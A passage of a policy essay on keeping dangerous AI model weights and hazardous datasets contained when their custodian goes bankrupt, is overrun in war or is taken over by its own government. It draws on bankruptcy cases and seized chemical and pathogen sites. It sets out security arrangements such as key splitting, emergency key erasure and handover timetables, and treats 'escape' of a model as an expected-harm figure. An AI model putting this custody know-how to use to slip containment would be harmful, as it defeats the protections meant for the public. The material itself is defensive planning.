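Builder.ai was the first prominent failure of the current AI boom. Its parent company, Engineer.ai, entered Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025. The company had promoted an AI system for building apps, and critics alleged that human programmers had done much of the work. The proceedings concentrated on suspected fraud and exaggerated claims about AI. The law firms Morgan Lewis and Baker Donelson both conclude that the case did little to settle how courts will treat weights, datasets or AI licences.

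It does show that a trustee needs technical help from the start. Someone has to establish whether the company has a real model, who owns it and where the copies are before anyone can assess whether it is dangerous. Chafetz and colleagues want bankruptcy lawyers to work with engineers partly for this reason, but mainly so that creditors are not misled about the model's value.

An auction could also make a working AI business affordable to many more buyers. If a developer once valued at $1 billion sold for 3 per cent of that, thousands of companies and wealthy individuals could pay the $30 million price.

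The winning bidder might not control every copy. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model technology in 2024, so a sale of the company would not bring the technology under one owner.

The genetic testing company 23andMe provides a better precedent for hazardous datasets. After going bankrupt in 2025, it tried to sell its customers' DNA records and other personal details, according to Baker Donelson. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general intervened, and the court appointed a privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the judge on a sale of personal data. The court approved a sale to a non-profit connected with the company's founder, but held that state privacy laws still applied and that the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy governed the sale. Outsiders can therefore influence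 a sale where personal data are involved, but the court in neither this case nor Builder.ai's had to decide what to do with a model that could help someone attack a hospital or make a pathogen.

These privacy protections would not apply to a dataset of virus measurements because it contains no customer information, yet it could endanger far more people than a list of names and addresses. Congress could extend the ombudsman's role by requiring a court to appoint a security examiner before any sale of listed weights or biological data. The examiner could advise the judge in private on the danger, the bidders' security and whether the sale should happen at all.

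### Who could object to a dangerous sale

Creditors can object to a sale, but most of them want the highest price. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, can also object, but is mainly concerned with the integrity of the process. Companies that licensed data or software to the developer could argue that it has no right to transfer them. A safety researcher with no financial interest in the case might not have a right to be heard, even if they knew more about the model than anyone else in the courtroom.

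Governments have stronger powers. Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company but does not generally stop a government from enforcing laws that protect health and safety. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, could review a purchase by a foreign buyer and recommend that the president block it. The Commerce Department could also restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. All these powers work better against a foreign buyer than against an American one with poor security.

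The bidding cannot solve the problem alone. Suppose an American company bids $30 million for a withheld model and a national laboratory bids $5 million. The company's weaker security would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of escape, an escape would cause $20 billion of harm, and outsiders will match the model in six months. Over those six months, selling to the company instead of the laboratory adds about $100 million of expected harm. Creditors receive the extra $25 million, while the added risk falls on people who are not in court.

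A judge can approve a lower bid if it is better overall, for instance because regulators might block the higher one. But the trustee works for the creditors and would need a strong legal reason to give up $25 million of their money. A government could pay the difference, which on these figures would prevent $100 million in expected harm, but only if officials knew about the auction in time. They might not, since a company has no general duty to tell a security agency that it is running out of cash.

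### Why the transfer has to start early

Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights for at least the lifetime of the company, but the promise includes no instructions for a trustee. After a merger, it might be unclear whether that lifetime had ended. A buyer could keep the weights, sell them or delete them, subject to whatever laws and contracts applied. People who had relied on the promise would probably have no claim to the weights themselves.

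The obvious remedy, a contract that passes the weights to a successor if the developer goes bankrupt, may fail in the United States. Courts there generally don't enforce terms that take property from a company just because it has filed for bankruptcy. Without that rule, every well-informed creditor would demand such a term, leaving nothing for other creditors.

A last-minute gift is also risky. A trustee can often cancel a transfer made in the two years before the filing if the company was already insolvent and received too little in return. If a developer gave a valuable model to a national laboratory a month before failing, the trustee might take the model back and auction it.

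The developer should therefore arrange the handover while it is financially healthy. It could place the model or dataset in a trust with a public purpose, keeping the right to use it but no longer owning it outright. This is untested for model weights, and investors may object to losing control of something valuable. They would probably object less if the trust covered only models that the developer had already decided not to sell.

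Some customers ask for escrow, under which an outside agent holds a copy of the source code or weights and releases it if the supplier fails. Baker Donelson reports that this is becoming more common. Escrow helps customers that depend on a supplier's model, such as hospitals, but it would undermine containment of a dangerous model because one bankruptcy could release copies to dozens of customers. Escrow could instead help keep the model contained if the contract named a single secure successor as the only recipient.

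Companies can also fail too quickly for an orderly transfer. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, nine days after a news report raised doubts about the finances of its sister company. Moving several terabytes, checking them and training new guards would take more than nine days. The developer could reduce the work by giving the successor an encrypted copy at the start of custody, together with too few key shares to open it. Only the remaining shares would then have to move when the custodian closed. This arrangement creates another copy to protect, though the copy would be useless to a thief without the key.

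### What a handover plan needs

The successor must agree in writing, before the developer closes, to take the artefact. If a plan only names a national laboratory, the laboratory's director may not learn of it until the developer closes. The agreement should state the security level the successor will maintain and the uses it will allow, and both sides should renew it each year because budgets and directors change. A second successor should be ready in case the first withdraws.

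Choosing a successor involves a compromise. Another AI developer would have suitable machines and experienced staff, but it might want to exploit the model. A national laboratory is used to guarding secrets, but it would put the model in a government's hands. A university might be more independent but would rarely have the necessary security. Deleting the model may be better than transferring it to any of these institutions if outsiders will match its capabilities within a year.

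Money for continued custody must be outside the developer's estate before the developer fails. Under the earlier assumptions, guards and engineers for one building cost $2 million a year, so a separate fund of $4 million would give the successor two years to arrange permanent funding or delete the artefact. The fund should pay the successor directly, because if it paid the developer, a bankruptcy trustee might claim the money for the creditors.

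The key handover needs its own timetable. Before anyone destroys the old copies, the successor should restore the model on a machine with no network connection and compare its answers with those on file. The developer then issues new key shares to the successor's chosen holders and destroys the old shares. Both institutions can open the model during part of this process, so they should limit that period to a few days.

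The records should include the inventory, the access logs, the reasons for withholding the artefact, any promises or court orders that apply to it, and the results of dangerous-capability tests. Before signing for the inventory, the successor should check it against the shelves and servers with the overseer present. A missing item is much easier to trace while the people who handled it still work for the developer.

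Of everything the plan depends on, the engineers are most likely to be lost first. They can find new jobs within weeks, and the best may leave as soon as they hear rumours of trouble. The closure fund should pay at least two who know the storage system and two who know the model to stay for several months and then answer questions for a year. They should also record interviews and rehearse the handover while the company is doing well. Rehearsals often reveal a missing password or an undocumented program.

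The table gives an illustrative timetable based on how many months of cash a developer has left.

| Cash left | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 24 months | Successor holds an encrypted copy and rehearses restoring it every year |
| 24 months | Overseer checks the fund, the inventory and the successor's acceptance |
| 18 months | Successor restores the model and receives its key shares; developer deletes surplus copies |
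| 12 months | Developer stops using the artefact and destroys its last copy |

The overseer should be able to start each step of the handover, because managers trying to save a company will usually believe that new investment is about to arrive. A developer that spends its last year trying to sell a withheld model to raise cash is no longer a safe custodian. If a developer recovers after the handover, it can ask for the artefact back.

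The plan must also state what happens if no successor accepts. By default, named people should destroy a model or dataset judged too dangerous to release on a fixed date. If any three of seven key shares can open the files, at least five holders must destroy their shares to make every encrypted copy unreadable. They should do so on the fixed date unless the overseer has confirmed in writing that a successor has taken over.

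After a bankruptcy filing, the holders would need the court's permission to destroy the weights, because the weights may belong to the estate and destroying them could be an offence. A victim's lawsuit could also require the company to preserve them as evidence. Congress could remove much of the doubt by giving a trustee 90 days to find an approved successor for listed artefacts and requiring deletion if none accepts. The law could allow an exception if a judge orders one sealed copy kept and names someone to pay for guarding it.

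## War, state collapse and seizure

An armed group can remove the guards, the power supply, the inspectors and the court's authority in a single day, whereas a bankruptcy usually leaves the power on and a judge in charge for at least a few weeks. The successor named in the handover plan may be in the same city and may therefore be unable to take over.

### Why separate safeguards fail together

Suppose, with invented figures, that a custodian relies on guards, electricity, inspectors and courts, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, all four would fail in the same year about once in 160,000 years. Now add a 2 per cent yearly chance of war, during which each safeguard has an 80 per cent chance of failing. The chance of a war in which all four fail is 0.02 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.8 per cent a year, roughly 1,300 times the chance without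 war.

Adding a fifth local safeguard would reduce that figure by only 20 per cent, while adding one that still works in 95 per cent of wars, such as a key kept in another country, would reduce it by 95 per cent. Custodians planning for war should therefore check whether the same army could reach each safeguard.

### The bunkers at al-Muthanna

In 2010 Iraq declared two bunkers of old chemical weapons at al-Muthanna, northwest of Baghdad, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The Times of Israel's *Islamists take control of Iraqi chemical weapons site* reports that the complex held 2,500 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin, or their remnants. The 1991 Gulf War had damaged the munitions so badly that nobody had found a safe way to dispose of them, according to The Trench's *Threat posed by Islamic State's capture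 of Iraq's Muthanna CW site*. Iraq submitted a destruction plan in November 2013 and expected to start work by the end of 2014.

Islamic State fighters entered the site on 11 June 2014, detained the soldiers guarding it and took their weapons. At dawn the next day, the project's managers watched through the security cameras as the fighters looted equipment and then disabled the cameras. The attack also disrupted the disposal plan. Hart's *Chemical disarmament in conflict areas* records that in July Iraq told the OPCW it could not begin the destruction on time.

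The US government said that the Iraqi chemical weapons facility seized by Islamic State held no intact chemical weapons, according to South China Morning Post's *Iraq confirms ISIL jihadis seized chemical weapons facility*. Iraqi forces later recaptured the site, and in March 2018 the OPCW announced that Iraq had finished destroying its chemical weapons remnants. Islamic State did use mustard gas, but UN investigators concluded that it had its own production programme. The poor condition of the munitions therefore probably did more to protect the public than the soldiers did.

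### Two laboratories under occupation

In April 2023, days after war broke out in Sudan, fighters occupied the national public health laboratory in Khartoum. They expelled the technicians and used the building as a military base, according to Medical Xpress' *'Huge biological risk' after Sudan fighters occupy lab* (2023). The WHO's representative would not say which side had taken it, but a medical source told CNN it was the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army (*Fighting Disrupts Critical Laboratory in Khartoum*). The laboratory also had power cuts.

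The laboratory held measles, cholera and drug-resistant tuberculosis samples, and vaccine-derived poliovirus. WHO (2023) feared that untrained occupiers would infect themselves and then others, but said in the same statement that violence, closed hospitals, hunger and dirty water remained the greatest dangers to health in Sudan. The warning of a "huge biological risk" two days earlier should be read in that context. Several of these diseases were already circulating, so an escape would have added less harm than an escape of smallpox.

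WHO helped replace the laboratory's work within about four months. On 27 August it handed over equipment to upgrade a laboratory in Port Sudan to national status, according to its notice that September. The Port Sudan laboratory could take over testing, but its staff could not reach the Khartoum collection. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan doctors network says 284 health facilities resume operations in Khartoum* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a Sudanese doctors' network listed the Khartoum laboratory among the heavily damaged buildings. No public account seems to explain what happened to the samples.

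On 28 January 2025, as the M23 rebel group and Rwandan troops took Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, the Red Cross warned that power cuts and fighting threatened the national biomedical research institute's laboratory there. The laboratory's samples included Ebola virus, according to NDTV's *Lab Holding Ebola Virus In Congo's Goma At Risk Amid Fighting*.

Ten days later, WHO's representative said that the laboratory was safe. WHO had supplied fuel for the generator and worked with the Red Cross to bring food and water to the guards. Staff had also locked the laboratory remotely, according to *Lab holding Ebola in DRC's Goma 'safe'* (Du Preez, 2025). The representative was speaking from Kinshasa, across the country, so his assurance was weaker evidence than an inspection would have been. But no escape is known, and the laboratory kept working under M23.

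Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026 after unusual deaths in Ituri province, and the Goma laboratory tested samples from suspected cases, according to MSF's *DRC Ebola outbreaks*. M23's spokesperson described the laboratory as a major centre that operated around the clock, Africanews' *M23 plays down Ebola fears as WHO visits treatment centres* (2026) reports. By 7 June the laboratory had run out of testing supplies, according to Citizen Digital's *Ebola testing stalled in three Congo labs due to shortages, says WHO*.

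Three differences probably mattered. The guards in Goma stayed, outsiders could still deliver supplies, and the new rulers wanted a working laboratory. A custodian can prepare for the first two by storing fuel and food and agreeing in advance who will deliver more, but it has little influence over what new rulers want.

### Syria's chemical weapons after Assad

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out through the port of Latakia between January and June 2014, and several countries helped destroy them. Inspectors never accepted the declaration as complete.

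When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Israel bombed several known chemical weapons sites "so they won't fall into the hands of radicals", as its foreign minister put it (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The fear was reasonable, since nobody knew who would control the sites. But Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that a strike can scatter toxic substances and destroy the documents and equipment that inspectors need. Syria's UN ambassador later said that repeated Israeli attacks had at times halted destruction work and forced inspectors to cancel visits (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). Nobody has independently confirmed how much work the attacks prevented.

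Syria's new government let inspectors in from March 2025. Besides 26 declared locations, they had more than 100 others to consider, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had already reported to the OPCW, so reporting the site evidently did not secure it. The Syrian army opened an investigation. The report does not list the cylinders' contents.

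The inspectors left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of threats during the regional war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran. They returned and in May found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, along with materials for making sarin. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) reports that the authorities moved them to specialised storage.

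In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites and empty munitions to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under its supervision in Syria since 2014. On 24 November the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that inspectors had identified more suspected chemical weapons equipment early that month.

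In September, 19 of the 26 questions that inspectors had raised about Syria's original declaration were still open. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he did not expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* lists obstacles including land mines, damaged sites and records that Assad's officials hid or destroyed. The OPCW's director-general warned in October that unpaid dues could force the organization to curtail its work in Syria, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

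Syria's old government had been hiding chemical weapons for years, so its collapse created new dangers but also gave inspectors access they had never had. The OPCW holds that Syria's treaty obligations bind whoever governs it. The new government therefore had a clear legal duty from its first day, but it had no honest inventory of the weapons.

### Destroying stocks before the fighting arrives

The technicians in Khartoum could not secure or destroy their samples once fighters had forced them out. A custodian that wants to destroy a stock safely usually has to act while it is still unsure of the danger.

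On 11 March 2022, about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reuters reported that WHO had strongly recommended that Ukraine's health ministry destroy high-threat pathogens in its laboratories to prevent accidental releases. Ukraine, like many countries, had public health laboratories that studied dangerous diseases. WHO did not say when it had given the advice, which pathogens the advice covered or whether Ukraine had followed it.

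The advice was sound for ordinary disease samples, because shelling can break a freezer or cut its power, and a laboratory can often collect common strains again after a war. Rare strains are different because scientists may need them to check diagnostic tests or study how a disease has changed. A custodian that destroys its stock at every alarm will eventually do so unnecessarily. If Goma's staff had destroyed everything in January 2025, they would have lost a collection that, as far as anyone knows, stayed secure.

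Destroying samples can also look like a cover-up, because their owner can no longer use them to show that they were harmless. On 6 March 2022 Russia's defence ministry presented what it said were Ukrainian records of the emergency destruction of plague, anthrax and other pathogens, and called them evidence of a military programme. Five days later Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but Russia kept making the accusation.

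A custodian can reduce these drawbacks in peacetime. It can sequence the strains, store duplicates of the rare ones in another country, and give an outside body a list of what the custodian would destroy in an emergency. Witnesses could then check the destruction record against a list made before the war.

Such safeguards are slow to arrange during a crisis. In October 2025 the OPCW's governing council allowed faster on-site destruction of chemical weapons in Syria in exceptional cases, with verification and protection for workers, the environment and evidence of past attacks. Seven months later, officials were still discussing how to carry out the decision.

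### Takeover by the custodian's own government

A government that takes over a custodian in its own country can keep the same guards, locks and inventory and change only the purpose of the model or dataset. An inspector would not detect this change by counting the copies.

From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of American nuclear weapons, partly because Congress wanted civilians in control. From 1951 presidents transferred the weapons to the armed forces in stages, and by the late 1960s the military held nearly all of them. The weapons stayed under guard throughout, but the armed forces, which would use them in a war, now also had custody of them.

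Courts can reverse an unlawful seizure, but perhaps too late to protect information. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. A judge could also return a data centre, but officials could have copied the model weights by then. Fifty-five days is also nearly a third of a six-month lead over other models. A government may not need to take ownership at all, since the June 2026 directive took only hours to change who could use two Anthropic models.

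A change of purpose can also be an improvement. Syria's new rulers inherited weapons that the old government had hidden, and began declaring and destroying them. These rulers had been insurgents until they won, so whether a case counts as seizure by outsiders or takeover by a government can depend on when it is assessed.

Technical measures offer limited protection against a custodian's own state. A developer could give key shares to people abroad, but a government that considered the model a military asset would probably object, and it could order the holders at home to cooperate. A law that listed the permitted uses and gave a court or legislature its own copy of the access logs would offer more protection. It would not stop a government that ignored its courts, but it would make a change in how the model was used harder to hide.

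### Moving weights or making them unreadable

No army is publicly known to have captured a frontier model's weights, so the conclusions about AI here are inferred from these cases and from how the storage works.

| What is at the site | Moving it | Destroying the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in storage | One person can carry the disks | Makes them unreadable if no other copy of the key exists |
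| Weights on running servers | The servers need trucks and days | Leaves the decrypted weights in memory until someone erases them or cuts the power |
| Hazardous dataset | Usually as easy as moving weights | Works, except for extracts that researchers hold |
| Virus or chemical stock | Needs cold storage or specialised transport | Has no effect |
| Staff knowledge | Leaves with the staff | Has no effect |

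Information is far easier to evacuate than chemicals, which took more than five months to leave Syria. But the limits on outgoing data that slow a theft also slow an evacuation. Staff would have to carry disks past the fighting, so storing an encrypted copy elsewhere before a war starts is safer.

Ukraine did something similar with its public records. A week before the 2022 invasion, its parliament allowed government data to move to commercial clouds, and Amazon soon brought in portable storage devices to copy registers to data centres abroad. Ukraine wanted to avoid losing the data, so leaving the originals behind did not matter much. Staff moving a dangerous model also have to make the original unreadable.

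Cutting the power threatened the samples in Goma, but it helps contain an AI model by clearing the server's working memory, usually within seconds or minutes, and leaving only the encrypted files. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep servers running through a power cut, so an emergency plan must include switching off these backup supplies. The plan must also prohibit saving decrypted weights on local disks, because those copies would survive both the power cut and the destruction of the keys.

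Bombing a captured data centre would be a poor way to contain the models held there. Someone might already have copied the weights, and the bombing would probably destroy the logs that could show whether they had.

### Who gives the order and what a remote copy changes

People at the site see the danger first, but captors may detain them before they act, as happened at al-Muthanna. Headquarters is safer but may lose contact with the site. A sensible plan would let either group lock the site. Two employees on site could erase the local decryption keys without asking permission. The keys would also expire every day unless a team in another country renewed them, so servers that lost contact could not reload the model. The servers would have to erase their memory when a key expired, because a captor could otherwise keep running a model that was already loaded.

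Staff also need to practice emergency destruction. In April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after a collision. An official inquiry, which The Intercept published in 2017, found that the crew had little training for this and left some secret material intact. They had tried to destroy equipment by hand, whereas a device designed to erase its own keys can do so in a few seconds.

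A surviving remote copy makes the order much easier to give. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm and *H* the harm if captors get a readable model. Erasing the local keys makes sense when the chance of capture exceeds

*C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is $20 billion. If a remote copy exists, a false alarm might cost $5 million in lost work, and staff should erase the keys when the chance of capture exceeds about one in 4,000. If erasing the keys would destroy the only usable copy, at a cost of $1 billion, the threshold rises to nearly 5 per cent. Employees under fire cannot estimate such chances, but if a remote copy exists, they can follow the rule of erasing the keys whenever they are in doubt.

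Because the remote copy preserves the artefact, captors could try to force key holders to open it, and the host country could seize it. The copy therefore needs its own key, split into shares so that no one army can reach enough of them to unlock it. Deleting the copy should require a separate, slower decision that the overseer approves. If outsiders will match the model within months, the custodian may do better to keep no remote copy and accept that an emergency could destroy the model for good.

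The plan must also give staff a way to tell an attack from a lawful order. An employee who erases keys while police are serving a warrant could go to prison, and during a coup both sides may arrive with official papers. The custodian and the government should agree beforehand on which court or office can confirm an order, and through which channel. If staff cannot get confirmation, locking the site is the better choice where a remote copy exists, because the custodian can undo it later.

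Inspectors who returned to al-Muthanna could examine what was left in the bunkers, but a developer that recovers an occupied data centre would learn very little from finding every disk in place, because a model can be copied without removing the disks. The developer would need a record, sent abroad as events happened, showing that the encryption keys and the contents of the servers' memory were erased before the attackers reached the machines. Without that record, it should assume that someone has copied the model.
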